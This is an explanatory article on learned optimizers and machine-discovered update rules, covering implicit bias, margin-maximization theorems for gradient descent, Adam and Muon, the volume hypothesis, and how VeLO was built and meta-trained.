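# Learned optimizers and machine-discovered learning rules: how they work and what is known of their implicit biases

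## Update rules, and why they choose between equally good solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. The update rule is the procedure that turns training signals into those changes. Nearly all the update rules in everyday use are hand-designed optimizers, of which gradient descent is the simplest. Adam is more elaborate, and its variant AdamW remains the dominant choice for large language models, according to the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026).

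A learned rule is found by training or automated search rather than designed by hand. A computer tries candidate rules on many training problems, scores how well each one trains, and adjusts or replaces the candidates accordingly. Learned rules have found little practical use so far. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) gives two reasons for this. The rules often fail on tasks unlike those used to develop them, and developing them takes a great deal of computing. The paper's own rule eases both problems, since it took 4.5 GPU hours to produce and trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights better than a tuned AdamW did.

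Researchers mostly want better update rules to speed up training. But when many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the rule also helps determine which one the network ends up with. Mathematicians have proved which setting some hand-designed optimizers reach, at least in simple models, but most learned rules have no such proof.

### Loss, gradient and update

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. Gradient descent does exactly this: it subtracts the gradient, times a small step size, from the weights. Almost every other rule fits the same mould:

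w(t+1) = w(t) − U(gradient, state; θ)

w(t) is the weights after t steps, and U is the update. The state is whatever the rule keeps between steps, and θ is the set of numbers that determine how U behaves. In gradient descent, U is the step size times the gradient, there is no state, and θ is just the step size. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and moves the weight by the first divided by the square root of the second, so a weight with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. People choose the four numbers in Adam's θ, which are a step size, two decay rates for the averages, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so its U also takes the current weights as an input.

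In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) created a learned rule by replacing the hand-written U with a small neural network that has its own parameters and memory, and training those parameters. Many papers use θ for the weights of the network being trained and φ for the rule's parameters, and some write the update with a plus sign.

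### The inner and the outer loop

Producing a learned rule takes two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, in which the update rule trains a network on some task while the rule's parameters θ stay fixed. Each round of the outer loop picks a task, initializes a new network, runs the rule for some number of steps (an unroll), scores the result and changes θ to improve the score. Meta-training repeats this over many tasks. The hope is meta-generalization, meaning that the rule also works on tasks unlike those it was meta-trained on.

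The score is the outer objective. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote it as an average over tasks of a weighted sum of losses:

J(θ) = average over tasks of [ c₁·loss(w(1)) + c₂·loss(w(2)) + … + c_T·loss(w(T)) ]

If only the last weight c_T differs from zero, the outer loop rewards only a low loss at the end of training. If all the c's equal 1, it also rewards fast progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues cared about the final loss but trained with all the c's at 1, because the final loss gives information about only one step of each run. Both choices are still in use. Moudgil and colleagues scored their rule by average loss, while the team behind VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer that took far more compute to train, used the final loss. The outer objective can also measure something that never enters the gradient. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues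 (2020) computed it on validation data, which are examples held back from the inner loop's training, so their outer loop favoured rules whose networks did well on unfamiliar inputs.

One way to alter θ is to use calculus to trace its effect through every step of the unroll, as *L-SR1* (2025) describes. Another is to try random variations of θ and move toward those that score better. Learned-optimizer researchers have largely turned to the second kind of method, according to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026). When the rule is a readable program, the outer loop can edit the program itself.

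### Implicit bias in a model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and it multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds the results. Both weights start at zero. The only training example has input (2, 1) and target output 5. Every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits this example exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions.

Let e be the error, 2w₁ + w₂ − 5, and let the loss be e²/2. The gradient is then (2e, e), which is (−10, −5) at the start, where e is −5. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to (1, 0.5), where the output is 2.5, then to (1.5, 0.75), where the output is 3.75, and each further step also halves the error. Every step points in the direction (2, 1), so the weights converge to the only multiple of (2, 1) that gives zero error, which is (2, 1) itself.

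Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it raises both weights by the same amount at every step. The weights stay equal and, if the steps are small enough at the end, reach (5/3, 5/3). A third rule moves only the weight with the steepest gradient, which here is always the first weight, and ends at (2.5, 0).

| Update rule | Final weights | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
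| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 6.67 |
| Steepest weight only | (2.5, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |

All three rules fit the training data exactly, but their outputs on the new input (1, 3) differ by more than a factor of two. Along the line of exact fits, the output on (1, 3) equals 15 − 5w₁, which can be any number because the data don't determine w₁. The data do determine some predictions: on the input (4, 2), twice the training input, every exact fit gives 10. For inputs that point in any other direction, the output depends on the update rule. Predicting it requires knowing which exact fit the rule leads to, as well as the model, the data and the starting weights.

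This tendency to reach one solution rather than another, when both fit the training data equally well, is the rule's implicit bias. Varma and Hassibi (2025) explain in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* that a model with more weights than training examples typically has infinitely many perfect fits, which differ in how well they predict new data. No bias is best for every problem. If the true relation in the example were "output is 2.5 times the first input", only the third rule would be right about (1, 3). Varma and Hassibi find that the best bias depends on how the true weights are distributed.

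Adam reaches the same solution as sign descent. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proved that Adam and two related optimizers, starting from zero, converge to weights of equal size whenever an exact fit of a certain form exists, and (5/3, 5/3) has that form. The paper also constructed a classification problem in which gradient descent makes no errors on new data while these optimizers do barely better than chance.

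Each solution in the table is the smallest exact fit by some measure. (2, 1) has the least Euclidean length, (5/3, 5/3) has the smallest maximum weight, and (2.5, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values. Part of this pattern is general. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that in linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest its starting point, whatever the step size, as long as it converges to an exact fit. This is because, as in the example above, the gradient is always a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions those inputs span.

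Gunasekar and colleagues show that an update rule does not always end at the smallest solution by its own measure of size. The rule does reach that solution when there is only one training example, because the update direction never changes. The direction can change when there are several examples, and they give a case with three weights in which the rule misses its smallest solution however short the steps. So even a hand-designed optimizer with a one-line formula can have a bias that is not obvious from the formula.

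### Biases from other sources

A trained network's behavior depends on its architecture, training data and initial weights as well as its update rule, and the two-weight model can separate their effects. The architecture is the form of the function. If the designer forced the two weights to be equal, (5/3, 5/3) would be the only exact fit, and every rule that fitted the data would output 6.67 on (1, 3). Without that constraint, adding a second training example, with input (0, 1) and output 1, would leave (2, 1) as the only exact fit. With the original data and the same rule, gradient descent started from (1, 0) instead of (0, 0) ends at (2.2, 0.6) and outputs 4 on (1, 3).

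These influences are harder to separate in real networks. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examines networks with random weights and finds that, even before training, each architecture favours functions of a particular complexity. The paper also recounts an argument from earlier work that the choice among solutions depends mostly on the architecture and little on the update rule, because gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling of weights would. The evidence for this was preliminary, and it concerned only gradient descent, so it doesn't show what a learned rule would do.

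*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) tests whether the optimizer or the architecture is responsible for how well networks perform on test data. It compares networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of the data) with networks whose weights were drawn at random and happened to fit the training data perfectly, and repeats the comparison as the networks get wider or deeper. If test accuracy changes in the same way in both groups, the architecture is responsible. If it changes differently, the optimizer has added a bias of its own.

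Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and that the optimizer, along with the data and the rest of the training procedure, further limits which of those functions training can reach. They acknowledge that these roles overlap. For example, rewriting a model's weights as powers of other numbers pushes training toward solutions with many weights near zero, and they argue that changing only the update rule can have the same effect. An implicit bias therefore depends on both the update rule and how the model is parameterized.

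### Four families of learned rule

Learned rules differ mainly in what θ is and in where the learned part sits.

- A learned optimizer is a small neural network that takes in gradients and running averages and outputs weight changes; VeLO and Celo2 are examples.
- A symbolic rule is a readable formula or program, such as those that evolution found from empty programs in *AutoML-Zero* (2020), or those that language-model agents composed in a restricted programming language in the work of Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*.
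- A learned rule for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, can replace the hand-written loss with a neural network, as in DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues describe in *disco rl* (2025).
- A plasticity rule changes each connection using only signals available at that connection, for instance the firing times of the two neurons it joins, which Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, combined in a formula with six adjustable numbers.

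In every family, the outer loop can leave the implicit bias undetermined, as the two-weight model shows. Let a rule multiply the first gradient entry by θ₁ and the second by θ₂. One step from zero gives (2, 1) with θ = (1/5, 1/5), (5/3, 5/3) with (1/6, 1/3), and (2.5, 0) with (1/4, 0). All three settings bring the training loss to zero, so an outer objective that scores only training loss on this task rates them equally. Which one the search finds then depends on where it began or which other tasks were included. If the outer objective also scores the output on (1, 3), where the correct answer is 2.5, only (1/4, 0) is perfect. Confavreux and colleagues found something similar in simulated networks of spiking neurons. Once they had one plasticity rule that performed a given function, they could usually find several others.

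Metz and colleagues found that a learned optimizer was biased toward zero, although nobody had designed it to be. They ran it on the loss ½(x − y)², which is zero everywhere on the line x = y. Adam went to the nearest point on that line. The learned optimizer also went to the line, but then drifted along it toward (0, 0). The gradient could not have caused this drift, because it is the same at every point along any line parallel to x = y and so carries no information about where (0, 0) is. However, the optimizer also received the current weights as an input, and it had evidently learned to use them during meta-training.

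That test had only two weights, so its solutions could be plotted. A large network has billions of weights, and the set of solutions that fit its training data perfectly, where they exist, can't be plotted. If such a network's update rule was found by search, what researchers can infer about the network depends partly on whether they can measure or bound the rule's implicit biases, and partly on which arguments about training require gradient descent.

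## Which solutions hand-designed optimizers prefer, and how much it matters

Mathematicians understand the implicit bias of gradient descent better than that of any other update rule, and their strongest results concern classification. Suppose the two-weight model classifies inputs by the sign of its output and must put the input (2, 1) in class +1 rather than class −1. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ > 0 do this. The usual loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output times the correct label. This loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so a rule that keeps lowering it must make the weights ever larger, and they have no final values. Their direction (here, the ratio of w₁ to w₂) can still settle. A theory of implicit bias in classification predicts this direction, which alone determines how the model classifies every new input.

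### The margin

The margin measures how far a model is from misclassifying any of its training examples. For weights w and examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

γ(w) = the smallest value, over all i, of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the size of the weights. Without it, doubling every weight would double the margin even though no decision would change. If size means Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example.

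Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models on linearly separable data, where some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the separator with the largest ℓ2 margin, although the loss has no margin term.

This happens because each example contributes its input to the gradient, scaled by about e^(−m) once m is large. If m is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first example's factor is about 22,000 times as large. When the weights double, the ratio rises to about 485 million. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary count, and the weights, which are the sum of all past updates, line up with a positive combination of those examples. No small turn of these weights can move all the nearest examples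 farther from the boundary at once, so the margin is as large as it can be. The starting weights stay the same size while the total grows without limit, so they stop mattering too, whereas in the regression example a different start led to a different solution.

Convergence is very slow. The gap to the best direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why continued training is useful even after the model classifies every training example correctly. According to Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), standard results in learning theory imply that linear models with large margins generalize well, so the margin also connects implicit bias to performance on new data.

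### Sign descent, Muon and other norms

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method takes the update that lowers the loss fastest among all updates of a given size, and the methods differ in how they measure size. Measuring size by Euclidean length gives the direction of gradient descent. The ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute entry, gives sign descent, because it limits each entry separately and the best update therefore moves every weight by the full allowed amount. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, gives a rule that moves only the weight with the steepest slope.

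With (2, 1) as the only training example and a start from zero, the three rules lead to these directions and margins:

| Update rule | Direction of the weights | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Steepest weight only | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule gets the largest margin in its own norm. The rules can also classify new inputs differently. Sign descent puts (1, −1.5) in class −1, while the other two put it in class +1. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent maximizes the margin in its own norm in linear classification with an exponential loss, however many examples there are. They also found that in regression it can miss the solution that is smallest in that norm.

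Muon, a recent optimizer for large networks, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and its spectral norm is the largest stretch factor. Steepest descent in this norm keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all its nonzero stretch factors to 1, much as sign descent makes all the gradient's entries equal in size. Muon applies an approximate version of this step to a running average of the gradients.

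In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended the margin theorems to linear models with any number of classes, trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They proved that spectral descent, which is Muon without the running average, maximizes the spectral-norm margin, and that sign descent and Adam maximize the ℓ∞ margin.

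Fan and colleagues' proof for Adam leaves out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When they put it back in experiments, the weights first moved toward the solution with the largest ℓ∞ margin, then shifted toward the one with the largest ℓ2 margin once the gradients had become small compared with the constant. Earlier work had proved that Adam has an ℓ2 bias for this reason, but Fan and colleagues consider the training time needed to reach it unrealistic.

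### From linear models to networks

The results for networks mostly assume homogeneity, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number a multiplies the output by a^L, for some fixed L. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Networks of these units are homogeneous if they have no additive bias terms, and L is then the number of layers.

The conclusion is also weaker for networks. Their margin can have many local maxima, so the theorems guarantee only a KKT point, where the weights satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum but may not have the largest margin. Earlier work proved this for gradient descent and then for steepest descent in any norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to optimizers that average past gradients. If the step size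 shrinks fast enough and the direction of the weights converges, Muon tends to a KKT point for the margin measured by the largest spectral norm of any layer, and Adam tends to one for the ℓ∞ margin.

People often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. Gronich and Vardi show that the norm for this combination depends on the ratio of the two step sizes, so tuning the step sizes for speed also changes which solutions the combination prefers.

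They tested the predictions on networks with one hidden layer that classified 2,048 handwritten digits from MNIST as odd or even. Adam and its close relative Signum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins, Muon the largest spectral margin, and normalized gradient descent the largest ℓ2 margin. The same held for ordinary ReLU networks, which aren't smooth. The theorem covers those networks only under an extra condition that the experiments appeared to violate.

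### Adam's bias depends on the step-size schedule

The theorems for Adam required a step size that shrinks quickly. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, then examined the schedules that are more common in practice. They let the step size be proportional to t^α, so that α = 0 means a constant step size and a negative α means a shrinking one, and found three cases:

| Schedule | With three layers | What Adam favours |
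|---|---|---|
| α below 1/L − 1 | Shrinks faster than t^(−0.67) | Large ℓ∞ margin, like sign descent |
| α from 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | Between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | Large ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient's direction settles and has no zero entries |
| α above 1/L − 1/2 | Shrinks more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | A margin whose definition depends on the individual run |

A constant step size falls in the last row for any network with more than two layers.

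This happens because Adam scales each weight's update by a running average of squared gradients, which can shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. On the schedules in the last row, the gradients shrink slightly faster than the average can. Each weight's average then approaches a constant, largely determined by the early gradients, times a shrinking factor shared by all the weights. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate, fixed step size for each weight. It still tends to a KKT point for a weighted ℓ2 margin, but the weighting depends on the history of that run.

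Gronich and Vardi proved that, for deep linear networks on these schedules, no convex measure of size can describe Adam's preference in all runs, except a constant, which would express no preference. In networks with one unit per layer, they could get any final direction within a region by changing only the starting weights and keeping the same two-example dataset.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images. The schedule whose step size shrank fastest gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, and constant or nearly constant step sizes gave the smallest. This order persisted to the end of training with standard starting weights and the usual small constant in Adam's denominator.

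### Weight decay and mini-batches

Large models are usually trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly and is what AdamW adds to Adam. The margin theorems assume that the weights grow forever, and weight decay prevents this. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with weight decay of strength λ converges to a KKT point of a different problem, minimizing the loss while keeping the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below 1/λ. Their analysis places Muon in the same family as Lion, a symbolic rule found by automated search. AdamW has a similar limit on the size of the largest single weight.

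Most of the proofs also assume that each step uses the gradient from the entire training set, whereas practical training uses a small batch. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, found that using small batches can change the outcome even in linear models. Without momentum, they could guarantee correct classification only for full batches, and they constructed a dataset on which smaller batches fail. Momentum brings the rule close to the largest margin, and larger batches or longer averaging narrow the remaining gap. A technique called variance reduction, which corrects each small-batch gradient with an occasional full one, restores the full-batch bias exactly. With one example per step and no momentum, the rule can converge to a fundamentally different solution.

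### What the proofs assume

The assumptions behind these theorems concern the data, the architecture, the loss or the update rule. Replacing the optimizer with a neural network doesn't make the first three kinds of assumption any more doubtful.

| Assumption | Is there reason to grant it for a neural-network update rule? |
|---|---|
| Some weights classify every training example correctly | As much as for gradient descent; it depends on the data and architecture |
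| The network is homogeneous | As much as for gradient descent; it depends on the architecture |
| The loss falls off exponentially for well-classified examples | As much as for gradient descent; it depends on the choice of loss |
| Updates approach steepest descent in one fixed norm | No; the rule can combine gradients, averages and current weights in almost any way |
| The step size follows a schedule with known decay | No; the rule's own output can set the size of each step |
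| Late in training, the loss tends to zero and the direction of the weights settles | No; meta-training scores the rule on unrolls of limited length, and its behavior beyond them may differ |

The fixed-norm assumption can fail for learned optimizers. The one that Metz and colleagues tested drifted along a line where the loss was zero everywhere, whereas steepest descent stops when the gradient is zero. Adam's dependence on the step-size schedule suggests that the bias of a learned optimizer with running averages could also depend on the history of the run, and could not be derived from a short formula.

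The margin theorems don't strictly apply even to hand-designed optimizers like AdamW and Muon when they train large language models, because these models violate several of the theorems' assumptions. Most modern architectures aren't homogeneous, and Gronich and Vardi name non-homogeneous models as a direction for future work on Adam. A language model also can't reach zero loss on ordinary text, because many different words can follow the same passage.

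### Evidence that the optimizer changes the solution

The theorems show that optimizers can prefer different solutions, but whether the differences are large enough to matter is an empirical question. Pascanu and colleagues argue that they are, and that researchers should judge an optimizer by the kind of solution it finds as well as by its speed.

Their main example is Shampoo, an optimizer that multiplies the gradient by a matrix. This lets it account for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another, whereas Adam rescales each weight's update separately. Pascanu and colleagues expected Shampoo to make fewer wasteful movements and so produce more compact internal representations, which later training would disturb less. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in succession, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They tuned each optimizer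 separately and started them all from the same weights. Averaged over the three tasks, networks trained with Shampoo had lower test error at the end than those trained with stochastic gradient descent or AdamW, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions.

In another test, networks learned pairs of digits one after another, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. After training with Adam, a network was accurate only on the last pair, while a network trained with Shampoo kept part of its accuracy on the earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's step size didn't close the gap.

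These results show that the choice of optimizer can change what a network retains. They are weaker evidence about implicit bias in the strict sense, because networks that have forgotten an earlier task no longer fit all the training data equally well. The networks were also very small, and Pascanu and colleagues present the examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

Instead of rewriting the weights as powers, Pascanu and colleagues propose an update rule that multiplies each weight's gradient by |w|^β, with β above zero, so small weights hardly move unless the loss can't fall in any other way. The experimental support comes from earlier work on the rewriting, which they think is sometimes worth using even though it makes training slower and harder to tune.

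Differences between optimizers in such comparisons may simply reflect different stages of training. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing runs at equal training loss. Most of the effect of the learning rate then disappeared, but changing the strength of Adam's rescaling still changed how the updates were spread over the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, stronger rescaling lowered the loss on most examples but could raise it on the hardest ones.

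### The volume hypothesis

The opposing view is that generalization depends more on the architecture than on the optimizer. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. If so, drawing weights at random until some fit the data would usually give a network that generalizes well, and almost any update rule that fits the data will probably find a good solution too.

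Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) resembles this random drawing. In their central experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They described each trained network by how it labelled 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 labellings. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each labelling appeared. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks of infinite width, to estimate how often random weights that fit the data would give each labelling.

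The two sets of frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. In both, the same few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of the probability. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Adam and three other variants of SGD gave similar agreement, with small but measurable differences between optimizers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture's built-in bias is the main reason networks generalize, and that the optimizer has a secondary effect.

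Other experiments varied the update rule more widely. Huang, Emam and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free ones, and every version generalized far better than a linear model. Chiang, Ni and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis in its current form, used several gradient-free optimizers in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). On small training sets, where these optimizers are practical, they reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

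Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that random drawing can work in principle. They considered a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also explain the data, the large network's error rate is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The small network fits inside the large one in many ways, and each way leaves room for the weights to vary, so the good solutions fill a large volume. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, well below the large network's roughly nine million weights. A version of the result holds even when some training labels are wrong.

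The theorem describes randomly drawn weights and does not establish which weights an optimizer finds. Its guarantee also depends on the architecture containing a small explanation of the data.

### Tests that compare random drawing with training

Direct comparisons between randomly drawn networks and those trained by SGD have given mixed results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe two in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* found that the randomly drawn networks did worse, and attributed Chiang and colleagues' contrary result to how they chose starting weights and treated the loss. Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with methods from molecular physics and found that typical solutions often did as well as SGD or better, though in one of their examples this advantage vanished for wide enough networks.

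The first comparison used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more, so Pakman and colleagues tested training set sizes in between. They limited every weight to +1 or −1, which let them estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and adjusts its acceptance rule until it visits all the combinations about equally often. The adjustments show how common each combination is. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

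The test accuracies below, in percent, are for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. The trained networks used Adam on the full training set. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images similar to MNIST.

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
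| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

On both datasets the gap narrows as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would fit the near-equality that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 examples, although they studied an easier two-class task and approximated the random networks.

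However, the trend depends on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so training's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Training still had a clear advantage on both datasets with 600 examples. Nobody has made this comparison for a large modern network.

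Whether the volume hypothesis holds can also depend on the network's architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network that multiplies several matrices together. They proved that random drawing generalizes better as the model gets deeper but worse as it gets wider, and that gradient descent does better than random drawing in wide models.

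### Where the dispute stands

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The volume results make it unlikely that networks generalize only because of a special property of SGD. They are much weaker evidence about whether two optimizers reach the same solution, since most of them measure only accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. Mingard and colleagues, for example, count two networks as the same if they label 100 test images identically, even if the networks differ on other inputs or in how much they would forget during later training. Pascanu and colleagues are concerned with these kinds of difference, but their evidence comes from small networks. On current evidence, the architecture and data explain much of why networks generalize, but the optimizer can still change which well-performing network training produces. How large that change is in a frontier language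 model is unknown.

Unlike the margin theorems, the volume hypothesis can be applied to a learned rule without a formula for its update. But it assumes that the rule reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. The experiments support this assumption for SGD, its variants and some gradient-free methods, none of which was designed to find a particular kind of solution. An outer loop selects a rule for the results it produces, so a learned rule might favor some solutions out of proportion to their volume, including bad ones. Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), examined networks that had been poisoned so that they generalized badly. These networks occupied smaller volumes than normal ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but training still reached them.

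## How a neural-network optimizer is built, trained and tested

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a learned optimizer that was an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. They ran a copy on each weight of the network being trained, and optimized the LSTM's own parameters by backpropagation through the unrolled training steps. Most later designs also apply one small network to every weight, so that the same rule can train networks of any size, but they differ in how much of the update that small network controls. Nearly all of the update in VeLO (2022) is learned, while much of it in Celo2 (February 2026) is designed by hand.

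### VeLO's two networks

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to build a learned optimizer with no settings to tune. A network stores its weights in tensors, which are arrays such as the weight matrix of one layer. Because a network has far fewer tensors than weights, their design can run a much larger calculation for each tensor than for each weight.

VeLO has one network of each kind. The per-tensor network is an LSTM with 512 hidden units. The per-weight network has two hidden layers of only four units each, and its parameters come from the LSTM. Each training step goes as follows:

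1. VeLO updates its running averages. For each weight it keeps three averages of the gradient, over short, medium and long time spans, and one of the squared gradient. It also keeps averages of the squared gradients by row and column, which take little memory, and averages of the loss.
2. It summarizes each tensor. The summary covers the spread of the averages, the number of dimensions, whether the loss is falling or rising, and how much of the run is over. The user has to supply the total number of steps in advance for VeLO to compute the last item.
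3. The LSTM processes each tensor's summary together with a signal pooled from all the tensors. It outputs one number that scales the tensor's step, and a list of mixing proportions.
4. VeLO mixes a stored bank of parameter sets in those proportions. This gives a per-weight network specific to that tensor and that step.
5. The per-weight network takes in each weight's gradient, averages and current value, and outputs a direction d and a magnitude m.

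The basic update is β·d·e^(αm), where α and β are small constants. VeLO also multiplies it by the LSTM's step size and by the Euclidean length of the tensor, so a tensor with larger weights gets larger updates, all else being equal.

This design does not force the update to vanish when the gradient does, so VeLO could share the 2020 optimizer's drift toward zero. Whether it does depends on its meta-training.

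### Meta-training by evolution strategies

A generator created VeLO's meta-training tasks by picking a type of network, a dataset, a loss and various sizes at random. The types included image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers. The generator also altered some tasks, for example by rescaling the weights, delaying the gradients or lowering the numerical precision. A separate network predicted how long each task would take, so that meta-training could favor the quick ones.

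The outer loop has to find out which changes to the rule's parameters θ would lower the outer objective J. Backpropagation through thousands of steps is unreliable here, because a tiny change in θ can send training down a completely different path. Metz and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, which need only the score of each run. The method adds a random perturbation ε to θ and trains a network with the altered rule. It then subtracts ε from θ and trains a second network from the same starting weights on the same data. Many such pairs give the estimate

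gradient of J ≈ average of ε · [J(θ + ε) − J(θ − ε)] / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the perturbations. Suppose θ is a single number, σ and ε are both 0.1, and the two runs end with losses of 2.0 and 2.4. This pair gives 0.1 × (−0.4) / 0.02 = −2, which suggests that raising θ would lower the loss. Averaging over many perturbations also smooths J, so the estimate depends less on the accidents of any one path.

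Every estimate used complete training runs. Shorter stretches would have needed much less compute, but complete runs made it easy to use the final training loss as the outer objective, and the team found that this led to lower losses than targeting the average loss. As a side effect, VeLO's loss can level off or even rise partway through a run.

Losses on different tasks have different scales, so when Metz and colleagues trained VeLO, they rescaled each task's gradient estimate to the same length before averaging the estimates. They acknowledge that the outer loop then no longer has a well-defined objective. This makes it harder to infer VeLO's implicit biases from what it was trained to do, because the outer loop did not consistently optimize any one score.

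VeLO's meta-training also depended on human judgment, because the team adjusted the process as it ran, in four phases. They moved to larger tasks when they saw signs of overfitting to the small ones. When some test runs diverged, they went back to an earlier version of θ and doubled the number of tasks per update. Finally, they raised the maximum length of a run from 20,000 to 200,000 steps because VeLO did poorly on long runs. Meta-training took about a month and used slightly more than 4,000 of Google's TPU chips at its peak, or about 4,000 TPU-months in total. The compute required limited the team to one full-scale run, so nobody knows how much a second run's rule would have differed, in its implicit bias or in other ways. They describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate.

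### VeLO's tests and failures

The main test used 83 small tasks that resembled those of meta-training, each of which a single chip could finish in under an hour. Metz and colleagues ran VeLO once per task for 10,000 steps, tuned Adam's step size over 15 values, and measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the same training loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also beat NAdamW, a more flexible variant of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task.

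These speedups are measured in steps rather than time. VeLO's update takes about 46 times as much computation per weight as plain gradient descent's. Since the update is often a small part of the training step, the overhead in practice ranged from minimal to twice the computation used in training.

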